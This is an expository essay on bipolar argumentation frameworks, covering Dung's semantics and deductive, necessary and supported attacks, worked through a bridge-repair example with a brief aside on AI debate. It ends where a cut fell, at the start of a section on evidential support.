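# Support relations and joint subclaims in bipolar argumentation frameworks

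## What does an attack graph record, and what does it leave out?

Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence and logic that studies which claims a reasoner can hold when the reasons for and against them conflict. Much of it uses graphs in which each node stands for an argument and each arrow for a relation between two arguments. A fixed rule determines which arguments a reasoner can accept together. In the oldest and best-studied version, every arrow means attack. A bipolar argumentation framework adds a second kind of arrow, which shows that one argument supports another. Researchers use such graphs to model negotiation, practical decisions and debates.

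Take a bridge that has closed for repairs. An engineer puts forward claim C, "the bridge can reopen", and C needs all of the following:

- S1, "the cables passed inspection"
- S2, "the deck carries the load"
- S3, "the repair used the specified steel"

A critic answers with X, "the deck gauge was faulty", which attacks S2. The engineer replies with Y, "the gauge was recalibrated before the test", which attacks X. Either a load test or an engineering model would be enough to establish S2, and so far the engineer has only run the load test. Most people can see at once that if Y is untrue, X stands, S2 falls, and the bridge stays shut. The last step, from S2 falling to the bridge staying shut, is harder to derive from a graph than it looks.

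### Attack frameworks and their extensions

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced the attack-only framework in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). He set out to formalise an old saying about quarrels, that the one who has the last word laughs best. An attack framework, which Dung calls an "argumentation framework", is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs of them. A attacks B if the pair (A, B) is in that set. The framework represents only which arguments attack which, not their internal structure.

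A set S of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member of S attacks a member of S, which also rules out any argument that attacks itself. S *defends* an argument A if, for every B that attacks A, some member of S attacks B. (Dung wrote "acceptable with respect to S", but Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, prefer the more intuitive "defends".) A conflict-free set that defends all its members is *admissible*. Such a set represents a position someone could hold in a discussion without self-contradiction and with an answer to every objection. In the bridge case, {S2} is not admissible, because X attacks S2 and no member of the set attacks X, but {S2, Y} is. The empty set is admissible in every graph because it has no members to defend.

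A *semantics* is a rule that selects which sets of arguments, called extensions, a reasoner may accept as a whole. The main semantics all require admissibility but differ in what else they require.

The *grounded extension* is the most cautious choice. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The computation starts with the empty set and applies F repeatedly until the result stops changing. For a finite graph, this always ends at the smallest set that F maps to itself, which is Dung's definition of the grounded extension. With the six arguments of the bridge case and the two attacks (X, S2) and (Y, X), the steps are as follows.

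1. F(∅) = {C, S1, S3, Y}. The empty set attacks nothing, so it can defend only those arguments that have no attackers. That leaves out S2, which X attacks, and X, which Y attacks.
2. F({C, S1, S3, Y}) = {C, S1, S2, S3, Y}. Y is now in the set and attacks X, so the set defends S2.
3. F({C, S1, S2, S3, Y}) gives the same set back, and the process stops.

The grounded extension contains every argument except X. Baroni and his co-authors also describe such results with labels. An argument is accepted if it is in the extension, rejected if a member of the extension attacks it, and undecided otherwise. Here X is rejected and no argument is undecided.

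Undecided arguments occur when attacks form a cycle. In Dung's own example, two people whose countries are at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. One says that the other's government does not recognise his, and the other replies that the non-recognition is mutual. These two arguments attack each other, so neither is unattacked and the grounded extension is empty. Then the first speaker adds that the other side's government is a terrorist government, which attacks the reply. Nothing attacks this new argument, so it enters the grounded extension at the first step. It defends his opening argument, which enters at the second.

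A cautious reasoner accepts neither side of a standoff, while a bolder one picks a side. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set, so the quarrel before the final remark has two, one for each speaker. A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, so it leaves no argument undecided. *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs* (Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2013) gives a five-argument graph on which the grounded, preferred and stable extensions differ. In it, *a* and *b* attack each other, *b* also attacks *c*, and the remaining attacks form a ring: *c* attacks *d*, *d* attacks *e*, and *e* attacks *c*. Accepting *b* rules out *a* and *c*. Since *c* is the only attacker of *d*, the reasoner can then accept *d*, which rules out *e*. The set {*b*, *d*} is both preferred and stable. Accepting *a* instead rules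 out *b*, but the reasoner can't accept any argument in the ring, because each one attacks the argument that would defend it. So {*a*} is preferred, but it is not stable because it attacks nothing in the ring. The grounded extension is empty because every argument in the graph has an attacker.

Every attack framework has at least one preferred extension, but some have no stable extension. The smallest example is a single argument that attacks itself. Dung also proved that if a framework contains no infinite chain of arguments in which each one is attacked by the next, its grounded extension is also its only preferred extension and its only stable one. A finite graph meets this condition exactly when its attacks form no cycles. The bridge graph has no cycles, so switching among these three semantics will not fix the problems with it described below.

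### Adding a support relation

As Baroni and his co-authors put it, arguments in an attack framework lose their origin, their structure and everything else except their identity. This is by design, and it let Dung show that several formalisms for default reasoning are special cases of the theory, as are the stable marriage problem and the classical solutions of cooperative games. But Baroni and his co-authors also warn against treating the graph as a complete tool for argumentation, because evaluating it is only the second of three steps. Someone must first build the arguments and attacks from a body of knowledge, and then, after the evaluation, draw conclusions from the accepted arguments.

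An attack graph leaves out, among other things, the structure most people would call an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. In an attack graph, that support is either internal to a node, where the graph doesn't show it, or, if premise and conclusion are separate nodes, not recorded at all.

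Amgoud, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex point out in *On the bipolarity in argumentation frameworks* that in Dung's setting an argument can support another only by defending it, that is, by attacking its attacker. Their example is a newsroom dispute over whether to publish a story. The argument for publishing is that the story is important. One reporter objects that it concerns a private person who has not agreed to publication, and another answers that this person is a minister and therefore a public figure. A further reporter says the story is important because it concerns public health. The point about the minister defends publication by attacking the objection to it, so a graph of attacks can record it. The point about public health gives a reason for the original claim but answers no objection, so no attack arrow would connect it to the other arguments.

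Amgoud and her colleagues therefore proposed a second relation, support, which is independent of attack. In the notation of Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, a *bipolar framework* is a triple ⟨A, R_att, R_sup⟩, where A is a finite, non-empty set of arguments, and R_att and R_sup are sets of ordered pairs for attack and support. If R_sup is empty, the triple is an attack framework. In the bridge example, R_att still contains (X, S2) and (Y, X), and R_sup contains (S1, C), (S2, C) and (S3, C). If the load test and the engineering model are added as separate nodes, L and M, then R_sup also contains (L, S2) and (M, S2).

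The definition does not specify what accepting a supporter commits a reasoner to, and researchers have given several incompatible answers. It also treats all five support arrows the same way, although C needs all of its supporters and S2 needs only one. For a related reason, *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (Müller, Vesic and Yun, 2026) defines support from sets of arguments to single arguments instead of between pairs. When an argument has several premises, only a set of other arguments can compel a reasoner to accept it.

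### Linked premises and convergent reasons

Philosophers who study everyday arguments noticed this difference between C and S2 long before anyone drew it in a bipolar framework. In *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, Yu (2025) summarises the usual view that premises work jointly in a *linked* argument and separately in a *convergent* one. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, traces the two terms to a 1977 textbook by Stephen Thomas. His example of a linked argument is that there is no life on Mars, because its atmosphere is in a stable equilibrium and would not be if there were life there. Neither premise supports the conclusion without the other. His convergent example is a case against capital punishment that cites human rights codes, the impossibility of reversing a mistake, the lack of any extra deterrent effect and the fact that prison also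 prevents repeat offences. Someone who rejects the point about deterrence must still answer the other reasons.

Clear cases of linked and convergent arguments are easy to find, but a general test for telling them apart is not. Yu repeats an example from the philosopher James Freeman that can be read either way: his swimming suit is wet, his hair is plastered down, therefore he has been swimming. One family of tests suspends a premise and checks how much support remains for the conclusion. Yu objects that such tests assume the premises are true. Consider the argument that an air conditioner is better than a fan because it is cheaper and easier to install. The argument looks convergent, but both premises are false, so suspending either one leaves the conclusion with no support, and the test classifies the argument as linked.

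Freeman's own criterion is based on form instead. Premises are linked if the rule of inference behind them has a variable that occurs in at least two premises and not in the conclusion. "Petersen is a Swede, most Swedes are not Catholic, so Petersen is probably not Catholic" qualifies because the class of Swedes appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. Hitchcock (2015), in *Freeman's Syntactic Criterion for Linkage*, approves of much of this but shows that it goes wrong on conjunctions. The rule that leads from several statements to "all of these are true" has no such variable, so Freeman classes the argument as convergent, yet refuting one premise proves the conclusion false. If "the bridge can reopen" is shorthand for "S1 and S2 and S3", the subclaims therefore count as convergent reasons under Freeman's criterion, even though an argument with convergent reasons is supposed to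 survive the loss of one.

The bridge case stipulates more than the labels "linked" and "convergent" imply. Linked premises need not all be necessary. Hitchcock's 2014 paper adds the false and unneeded premise "Mars is an asteroid" to the argument about life on Mars without harming the proof. C, however, needs each of its subclaims. Convergent reasons need not be sufficient individually. Freeman's standard example predicts an economic recovery from good indicators, a confident public and businesses that need to invest, and none of these settles the matter alone. The load test and the engineering model are each enough for S2, which makes them more like two separate arguments with the same conclusion. A graph therefore has to record whether a claim needs all of its supporters or just one, and it can do this without settling the philosophers' dispute.

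### Debates between AI systems

AI debate, a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided, also deals with large claims that rest on smaller ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each state an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Every statement allows many possible replies, so the possible debates on one question form a tree far too large to show anybody. An actual debate follows a single path through it. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one system says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They never discuss the other merits of the two places.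 If both players are strong, each has steered towards the branch that serves it best, so the outcome of the one path is evidence about the whole tree. This depends on the paper's central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A judge who has watched two systems argue only about the deck gauge must also know what the result means for reopening the bridge.

### When S2 falls and C stays

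If the engineer has to withdraw Y because no record of the recalibration exists, the graph with attacks only contains the arguments C, S1, S2, S3 and X, and the single attack (X, S2). The first step gives F(∅) = {C, S1, S3, X}, the arguments without attackers. The second step adds nothing, because no argument attacks X and so nothing can defend S2. The grounded extension is therefore {C, S1, S3, X}, and by Dung's theorem it is also the only preferred and the only stable extension. A reasoner who follows it accepts that the gauge was faulty and rejects the claim that the deck carries the load, but still accepts that the bridge can reopen.

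Requiring only admissibility does not help. Müller and colleagues note that admissible sets, unlike the stricter extensions, never force a reasoner to accept an argument, so there is room for doubt about C. But they also note that a supporter and the argument it supports can then be accepted or left out independently of each other. All sixteen subsets of {C, S1, S3, X} are admissible here, and eight of them contain C. A reasoner can therefore give up C, but nothing in the semantics connects that choice to the loss of S2.

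Somebody used to Dung's theory might object that the graph is badly drawn, and two ways of redrawing it do give the right answer. The first combines C and its subclaims into a single node, "the bridge can reopen because S1, S2 and S3", which X attacks as a whole, so the node falls when Y goes. Baroni and colleagues build the arguments in their main worked example in much this way, as small trees of rules. However, the graph no longer shows that S1 and S3 are unaffected, and a second claim that rests on S2 (such as "heavy lorries may cross") would need its own copy of the attack. The second way keeps the nodes separate and adds an attack from X to C. But another critic may argue that the cable inspector had no licence, and C will then survive the loss of S1 unless somebody adds another attack. In both cases, the person who draws the graph knows that C depends on S2 and works out the consequences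 by hand.

Dung's framework guarantees that an argument with no attackers is accepted. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex ask whether this is always desirable once support is included, or whether some arguments should need support to be accepted, or even to attack others. The guarantee is plainly wrong for C. The attack framework accepts C because it has no attackers, and nothing in a set of arguments and a set of attacks links C to S2.

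## What does "supports" mean, and which attacks follow from it?

In the bipolar version of the bridge graph, X attacks S2, and S2 supports C. Whether C falls too depends on what the support arrow means. In the frameworks that followed the first bipolar ones, support has a narrower meaning, and that meaning determines which further attacks the graph implies.

### Support without a fixed meaning

The general support relation goes back to Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2005), in *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*. It represents an unspecified positive link between two arguments. Polberg (2017), in *Intertranslatability of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, describes the original hope that support could stay as abstract as attack. Accepting an argument does not require accepting its supporters or the arguments it supports.

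In this model, support combines with attack to create new conflicts. If *a* supports *c* and *c* attacks *b*, there is a *supported attack* from *a* to *b*. If *a* attacks *c* and *c* supports *b*, there is a *secondary attack* from *a* to *b*. In both cases, the support can be a single arrow or a chain of arrows, and a set that contains both *a* and *b* is not conflict-free.

Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex also considered two stricter requirements. A set is *safe* if it is conflict-free and never attacks an argument that it also supports. It is *closed under support* if it contains every argument that its members support. They did not change Dung's notion of defence. According to Polberg, a set still had to answer only direct attacks, and to do so with direct attacks.

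This gives odd results on the bridge graph. X attacks S2, which supports C, so X has a secondary attack on C and no conflict-free set contains both. But admissibility does not require a defence against this attack, because it is indirect. The set {C, S1, S3} is admissible, and a reasoner may keep C and leave out X, although nothing attacks X. Requiring safety makes the results worse. Since S1 supports C and X has a secondary attack on C, no safe set contains both X and S1. A reasoner who believes that the deck gauge was faulty would have to give up the claim that the cables passed inspection.

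The two implied attacks assume different things about support. A supported attack makes sense if accepting *a* forces a reasoner to accept *c*, whereas a secondary attack makes sense if giving up *c* forces a reasoner to give up *b*. A support arrow justifies both attacks only if a reasoner must accept both of the arguments it connects or neither, which is rarely what people mean when they say that one claim supports another.

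In 2010, Boella, Gabbay and colleagues, in *Support in abstract argumentation*, criticized a later version of the model, which merged arguments linked by support into groups and let the groups attack each other. They pointed out that this version could lose admissibility in Dung's sense, and they also objected to how it defined attack when support is present. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Representing and Extracting Support via Complement-based Argumentation Frameworks*, also call general support problematic, but show that attacks alone can express the more specific kinds.

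### Deductive and necessary support

Boella and colleagues gave support a deductive meaning. An argument *a* *deductively supports* *b* if accepting *a* requires accepting *b*, so a reasoner who does not accept *b* cannot accept *a*.

Nouioua and Risch introduced a different meaning of "supports" in 2010 and revised their definitions in 2011. An argument *a* *necessarily supports* *b* if a reasoner must accept *a* in order to accept *b*, so a reasoner who gives up *a* must also give up *b*.

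The 2013 comparison by Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex gives an example in which the same support arrow can be read as necessary or deductive, depending on the background. A degree with honours supports getting a scholarship, and a bad mark attacks the claim that the student will get honours. If only students with honours can get the scholarship, the support is necessary, and the bad mark also rules out the scholarship. If students from families with modest incomes can get it too, honours are still enough but no longer required. A deductive reading then fits better, and the bad mark doesn't determine whether the student gets the scholarship.

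In their example of a purely necessary support, someone says that the room is dark, so he will light the lamp. A second person replies that the electric meter does not work, and a third adds that the electrician has found a failure. "The meter works" necessarily supports "the lamp will light", so the failure counts against both. The support is not deductive, because a working meter doesn't switch on a lamp.

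A football example shows the opposite. Liverpool wins the league if it wins its last match or if Manchester does not win its last match. Both supports are deductive, because either result is enough. An injury to Liverpool's best player attacks "Liverpool wins its last match". The injury should not count as a secondary attack on "Liverpool wins the league", because Manchester may still fail to win.

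### Deriving the implied attacks

A definite meaning for support determines which attacks to add. An attack from *a* to *b* means that a reasoner who accepts *a* cannot accept *b*, and each implied attack follows from this in two steps.

Suppose support is deductive, so that accepting an argument requires accepting whatever it supports. If *a* supports *c* and *c* attacks *b*, then accepting *a* requires accepting *c*, which rules out *b*. This justifies the supported attack from *a* to *b*. If instead *a* attacks *c* and *b* supports *c*, then accepting *a* rules out *c*, and therefore also *b*. This is a *mediated attack* from *a* to *b*, in which the attack on the supported argument extends to its supporter, against the direction of the support arrow.

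Now suppose that support is necessary. If *a* attacks *c* and *c* supports *b*, accepting *a* rules out *c*, which *b* needs. This is the secondary attack from *a* to *b*, and it follows the direction of support. If *c* supports *a* and attacks *b*, accepting *a* requires accepting *c*, which rules out *b*, so there is an *extended attack* from *a* to *b*.

| Implied attack from *a* to *b* | Pattern in the graph | Meaning of support that justifies it |
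|---|---|---|
| Supported | *a* supports *c*, *c* attacks *b* | Deductive |
| Mediated | *a* attacks *c*, *b* supports *c* | Deductive |
| Secondary | *a* attacks *c*, *c* supports *b* | Necessary |
| Extended | *c* supports *a*, *c* attacks *b* | Necessary |

Using an attack with the wrong kind of support leads to errors. The football example shows this for secondary attacks and deductive support. Supported attacks go wrong for necessary support in the same way. A lit lamp attacks the claim that the room will stay dark, but a working meter does not, since the lamp may be off. (Even with deductive support, Prakken found counterexamples to supported attacks when arguments have internal structure.)

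Names for these attacks vary between authors, so it is safer to identify them by their patterns. Nouioua and Risch used "extended attack" for every attack in their framework, direct or implied. Their 2010 paper did not yet include the pattern in the last row of the table. *On the Semantics of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2020) uses "supported" and "mediated" for the two patterns of necessary support as well.

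One can evaluate a bipolar framework by *reduction* to an attack framework, which means adding the implied attacks, deleting the support arrows and applying Dung's semantics to what remains. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex do this for a larger version of the scholarship example. The bad mark attacks honours, and honours and a modest income each support the scholarship. In the larger version, handing in a blank exam paper also supports "bad mark", and very good marks on every test support honours. Deductive support then implies a supported attack from the blank paper on honours and a mediated attack from the bad mark on "very good marks on every test". The grounded extension, which is also the only preferred and stable extension, consists of the blank paper, the bad mark, the modest income and the scholarship.

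If we read all the support arrows in the same graph as necessary support, the only implied attack is a secondary attack from the bad mark to the scholarship. The grounded extension then contains the blank paper, the bad mark, the modest income and "very good marks on every test". So the student loses a scholarship that the modest income should have secured, and has both a bad mark and very good marks on every test.

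A smaller example from Alfano and colleagues, about whether to play tennis, also has a different extension under each reading. "It is windy" attacks "it is raining", "it is raining" supports "the court is wet", and "the court is wet" attacks "we play". With necessary support, the wind has a secondary attack on the wet court, and the extension is {windy, play}. With deductive support, the rain has a supported attack on playing, and the extension is {windy, wet court}. The deductive reading matches the sentence "if it is raining, the court is wet", yet it leaves the court wet on a dry day. This is because nothing attacks "the court is wet", so Dung's semantics accepts it, and deductive support doesn't constrain the supported argument when the supporter is false.

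### Other ways to build the meaning in

The deductive reading predates this reduction. As Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex describe it, Boella and his co-authors translated each support into a chain of attacks between auxiliary arguments. If *b* supports *c*, then "*c* is acceptable" attacks "*b* does not support *c*", which in turn attacks "*b* is acceptable". Once some other argument defeats *c*, the middle argument is undefeated, and *b* is defeated as well. This has the effect of a mediated attack, but the translation does not produce supported attacks. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex also find the auxiliary arguments hard to interpret, because it seems strange to them that accepting *c* should count against "*b* does not support *c*". An advantage is that each support has its own node, which other arguments can attack. Villata, Boella and colleagues later used the method to model defeasible support,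 which is support that can fail.

For necessary support, *Cyclic Supports in Recursive Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) keeps the support arrows and changes two of Dung's definitions instead. Given a set S of arguments, an argument is *defeated* if a member of S attacks it or if one of its supporters is defeated. It is *acceptable* if all its attackers are defeated and all its supporters are acceptable. When the supports contain no cycles, these definitions give the same extensions as adding secondary attacks and deleting the supports.

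Their example is a restaurant menu. Fish and meat attack each other, as do white and red wine. Fish necessarily supports white wine, because the restaurant serves white only with fish. Without the support there would be four preferred extensions, one for each pairing of food and wine. The support adds a secondary attack from meat to white wine, which leaves fish with white, fish with red, and meat with red.

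A direct definition of necessary support is easy to get wrong, as Polberg shows with Nouioua and Risch's 2011 version. Let *a* necessarily support both *b* and *c*, and let *c* attack *b*. The set {*a*, *b*} should not be admissible, because it does not defend *b* against *c*. But the 2011 definition required a set to defend against an attacker only if the attacker and everything it depends on were outside the set. Here *c* depends on *a*, which is inside, so the attack did not count and {*a*, *b*} was admissible. A later version fixed this. The reduction does not have this problem, because the attack from *c* to *b* stays in the graph and {*a*, *c*} is the only preferred extension.

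### Reversing the arrows

Deductive and necessary support developed separately, but Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex show that they are dual, meaning that *a* necessarily supports *b* exactly when *b* deductively supports *a*.

By definition, "*a* necessarily supports *b*" and "*b* deductively supports *a*" both mean that accepting *b* requires accepting *a*. Reversing a support arrow and switching its type between necessary and deductive therefore doesn't change its meaning.

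Reversing the support arrows also preserves the implied attacks. If *a* necessarily supports *b*, then *b* deductively supports *a* after the reversal. When *d* attacks *a*, the secondary attack before the reversal and the mediated attack after it both run from *d* to *b*. When *a* attacks *d* instead, the extended attack before the reversal and the supported attack after it both run from *b* to *d*. Both versions therefore reduce to the same attack framework and have the same extensions, so a result about deductive support carries over to necessary support once the support arrows are reversed.

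Reversal also allows both kinds of support in one graph. C needs S2, so S2's support for C is necessary. Either a passed load test (L) or a favourable engineering model (M) would be enough for S2, so their supports are deductive. Reversing the three arrows that point to C makes every support deductive, so that C supports S1, S2 and S3, while L and M support S2. The mediated attacks from X then reach C, L and M. The example requires the attack on C. The attack on L is reasonable because the test relied on the gauge, but the attack on M is wrong because the model did not rely on it.

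The mistake here is in how the graph is drawn, because if a faulty gauge undermines only the load test, X should attack L and not S2. With that change M is safe, but S2 and C stand even if the engineer has no model, because L's deductive support never made S2 depend on L. Making S2 need some support requires a third notion, evidential support, which counts only if it can be traced back to arguments that need no support.

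### When one round of derivation is too weak

An implied attack can combine with a further support to imply another attack. Suppose that a flood has closed the road to the bridge, and consider four arguments with deductive support:

- *a*, "the river is in flood", supports *x*
- *x*, "the approach road is closed", attacks *c*
- *b*, "the quarry is sending its lorries over the bridge today", supports *c*
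- *c*, "lorries are crossing the bridge today"

One round of derivation adds a supported attack from *a* to *c* and a mediated attack from *x* to *b*. Accepting *a* requires accepting *x*, which rules out *c*, and accepting *b* requires accepting *c*. Therefore *a* and *b* are incompatible, but no attack connects them, so the set {*a*, *b*} is conflict-free.

Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, who found this problem, solve it with a *super-mediated attack*. An argument *a* has a super-mediated attack on *b* if *b* supports some argument *c* and *a* has a direct or supported attack on *c*. In the example, *a* has a supported attack on *c*, and *b* supports *c*, so *a* now attacks *b*. Every mediated attack fits this definition, so super-mediated attacks replace mediated ones.

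One can also derive attacks in rounds, treating the attacks implied in each round as attacks in the next, until no new ones appear. Müller defines deductive support this way in *Arguing with Doubt* (2024). Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex prove that a similar step-by-step definition gives exactly the direct, supported and super-mediated attacks.

They also give a simple description of the result in terms of coalitions. The *coalition* of an argument is the argument itself together with everything it supports, directly or through a chain. In the full reduction, *a* attacks *b* exactly when some member of *a*'s coalition directly attacks some member of *b*'s. If *a* itself directly attacks *b*, the attack is direct. If only the attacking member is further along a chain from *a*, the attack is supported. If only the attacked member is further along a chain from *b*, it is mediated. If both are further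 along, it is one of the new super-mediated attacks. In the example, the coalition of *a* is {*a*, *x*}, the coalition of *b* is {*b*, *c*}, and *x* attacks *c*.

### Closure under support

If support is deductive, a reasoner who accepts an argument should also accept whatever it supports. The set {*a*, *b*} violates this requirement because it contains neither *x* nor *c*. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex prove that the super-mediated attacks restore it, in the sense that the largest conflict-free sets of the full reduction are exactly the largest sets that contain no direct attack and are closed under support. "Largest" means that no arguments can be added without breaking the conditions. In the flood example, these largest sets are {*a*, *x*} and {*b*, *c*}.

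Such a set must be closed. Suppose *a* supports *b*, and S is a largest conflict-free set that contains *a* but not *b*. Adding *b* to S must create a conflict, so *b* either conflicts with some member *d* of S or attacks itself. In the full reduction, *a* attacks everything that *b* attacks, and everything that attacks *b* also attacks *a*. So *a* would already conflict with *d* or with itself, and S would not be conflict-free.

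Conversely, suppose a closed set has no direct attacks inside it. The set contains the whole coalition of each of its members, so an implied attack between two members would require a direct attack inside the set. Since there is none, the set is also conflict-free in the full reduction.

This theorem concerns conflict-free sets. In the flood example, the repair does not change the grounded, preferred or stable extensions. After one round, *x* already attacks *b*, nothing attacks *x*, and the grounded extension is {*a*, *x*} with or without the super-mediated attack.

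The repair does change them if *c* also attacks *x*, on the ground that lorries could not be crossing if the road were closed. One round then adds supported attacks from *a* to *c* and from *b* to *x*, and mediated attacks from *x* to *b* and from *c* to *a*. Together, *a* and *b* now attack both *x* and *c*, so {*a*, *b*} is a stable extension, although it contains neither. In the full reduction, *a* and *b* attack each other, so {*a*, *b*} is not a stable extension.

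In the full reduction, everything that attacks a supported argument also attacks its supporter, so a set that defends the supporter also defends the supported argument. Grounded, preferred and stable extensions contain every argument they defend, so they are closed under support. The same reasoning works with mediated attacks alone, without the supported attacks, which is how Alfano and colleagues treat deductive support. (For necessary support they add only secondary attacks.) But mediated attacks alone do not guarantee closure under semantics based only on conflict-freeness, such as the naive semantics that Nouioua uses alongside stable semantics. A *naive extension* is a maximal conflict-free set.

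For sets that are merely admissible, even the full reduction does not guarantee closure, and no other set of attacks on the same arguments could. Suppose a graph contains only two arguments, *a* and *b*, with no attacks, and *a* deductively supports *b*. A reasoner should be able to accept both arguments, only *b*, or neither, but not *a* alone. If an attack framework on these arguments allows {*a*, *b*}, it contains no attacks, so {*a*} is also admissible. Müller therefore adds closure as a separate condition for admissible sets.

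*Non-flat ABA is an Instance of Bipolar Argumentation* (2023) studies assumption-based argumentation, a formalism that derives claims from assumptions. It avoids the reduction by defining extensions on the bipolar graph itself. A reasoner who accepts an argument must also accept what it supports, and can answer an attacker by attacking anything in that attacker's closure. This semantics cannot be translated into Dung's frameworks.

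Logicians have an independent reason to want closure, since anyone who accepts the premises of a rule that allows no exceptions should accept its conclusion. In *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support*, Cramer and Friese (2026) study arguments built from inference rules and record each use of an exceptionless rule as a deductive support. The only function of these supports in the semantics is to pass rejection back. If a conclusion cannot be accepted, this counts against the arguments it came from. Cramer and Friese relate this to contraposition in classical logic, by which "if *p* then *q*" yields "if not *q* then not *p*". They also ensure that rejection starts with an attack, so that an infinite chain of supports cannot reject its own members without one.

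Some researchers think a reasoner should sometimes be able to accept the premises without drawing the conclusion. Suppose *a* supports *b*, and *b* and *c* attack each other. Under the deductive reading, someone who accepts *c* has to give up *a*. Müller and colleagues propose a weaker form of closure that lets this person accept both *a* and *c* and suspect that the step from *a* to *b* is faulty without being able to say why. Under their stronger form, a reasoner may accept the premises and reject the conclusion only by accepting something that counts against the inference itself.

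With the weaker form, an argument can affect another only if a path of attack and support arrows leads from the first to the second, whereas with the stronger form, *c* affects *a* without such a path. Adopting mediated attacks therefore means accepting this backward influence.

### Arguments that attack themselves

The full reduction can make an argument attack itself even if it does not do so in the original graph. By the coalition description, this happens exactly when the argument's own coalition contains a direct attack. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex list the possible cases: the argument attacks itself from the start, supports its own attacker, attacks something it supports, or supports two arguments of which one attacks the other. The last case includes supporting a self-attacking argument, since the two supported arguments can be the same.

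This outcome is reasonable, since accepting such an argument would require accepting a conflict. By duality, an argument attacks itself under necessary support when the arguments it needs conflict. If the cables could pass inspection only with a different steel from the one specified, S1 would attack S3. C needs both, so it would attack itself, and no extension could contain it.

Implied self-attacks also show that one has to use the same attacks when checking for conflicts and for defence. Polberg considers an argument *a* that both supports and attacks *b*, which gives *a* a mediated attack on itself. If the conflict check counts only direct attacks but the defence check also includes mediated ones, then {*a*} is conflict-free and defends *a* against *a* by attacking *a*. It even defends *b*, although *a* attacks *b* directly.

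Adding closure as a separate rule without the mediated attacks can also fail. In another of Polberg's examples, *a* supports *b*, and *b* attacks itself. Without mediated attacks, nothing attacks *a*, so any set that contains all the arguments it defends must include *a*. Closure then requires *b*, which no conflict-free set can contain, so no set meets all the requirements. In the full reduction, both arguments attack themselves and each other, so the grounded extension is empty.

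### The bridge under each reading

C needs all three of its subclaims, so each is a necessary supporter. Müller, who gives arguments explicit premises and conclusions, describes a similar case. If an argument has several premises and another node merely restates one of them, that node is a necessary supporter, because nobody can accept the argument and reject its premise.

After the engineer withdraws Y, the only direct attack is the one from X to S2. S2 necessarily supports C, so there is a secondary attack from X to C. S1, S2 and S3 attack nothing, so there are no extended attacks, and a second round adds nothing either. The reduced framework contains the five arguments C, S1, S2, S3 and X and the attacks (X, S2) and (X, C). The computation of the grounded extension is short:

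1. F(∅) = {X, S1, S3}, the arguments without attackers.
2. F({X, S1, S3}) = {X, S1, S3}, because nothing attacks X and so nothing can defend S2 or C.

The grounded extension is {X, S1, S3}. The bridge stays shut, and the claims about the cables and the steel are unaffected. The attacks form no cycle, so this is also the only preferred and stable extension.

If the engineer finds the recalibration record, Y returns and attacks X. Y's return adds no further implied attacks. F(∅) is now {Y, S1, S3}. No arrow connects Y and C, but Y defends both S2 and C by attacking X. The second step therefore restores C and gives {Y, S1, S2, S3, C}, and the process stops there.

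Support arrows also spare the person drawing the framework from adding indirect attacks by hand, as the attack framework required. A critic who says that the cable inspector had no licence attacks S1, and the secondary attack on C follows. If "heavy lorries may cross" also needs S2, adding one support arrow exposes that claim to X.

Müller explains why it is a mistake to read "S2 supports C" deductively, as saying that S2 establishes C, when C has several premises. In his example, Alexa is a certified meteorologist and says that it will rain next week, so it will rain. A newspaper interview shows that she did say so, but someone can accept the interview and still reject the forecast on the ground that she never finished her degree. The interview supports only one of the two premises. Similarly, someone can accept that the cables passed inspection and deny that the bridge can reopen. Only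 the three subclaims together could deductively support C, and an arrow between two arguments cannot express that.

Under the misreading, X again attacks S2, but nothing supports S2 in this graph, so there is no mediated attack. X supports nothing, so there is no supported attack either. The reduced framework contains only the attack (X, S2), so the grounded extension is {X, S1, S3, C}. C survives the loss of S2, as it did in the graph with no support arrows.

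The deductive misreading also adds attacks that should not exist. Suppose that Y is restored, so that all three subclaims are safe from X, and that a new argument W, "the approach road is flooded", attacks C. Under necessary support, no further attack follows. The grounded extension is {W, Y, S1, S2, S3}, and the bridge stays shut although the repair was sound. Under the deductive misreading, each subclaim supports C, so W gets a mediated attack on S1, S2 and S3, and the grounded extension shrinks to {W, Y}. Because the road is flooded, a reasoner would have to reject the claims that the cables passed inspection, that the deck carries the load and that the repair used the specified steel.

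## Must support end in evidence, and what if it runs in a circle?

When X attacks only the load test, L, the claim S2, "the deck carries the load", should fall unless the engineer also has a favourable engineering model, M. Deductive support cannot make S2 fall, and necessary support would make it fall with L even if the engineer has M. S2 needs at least one source of support, and that support must rest on evidence.

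### Support that starts from evidence

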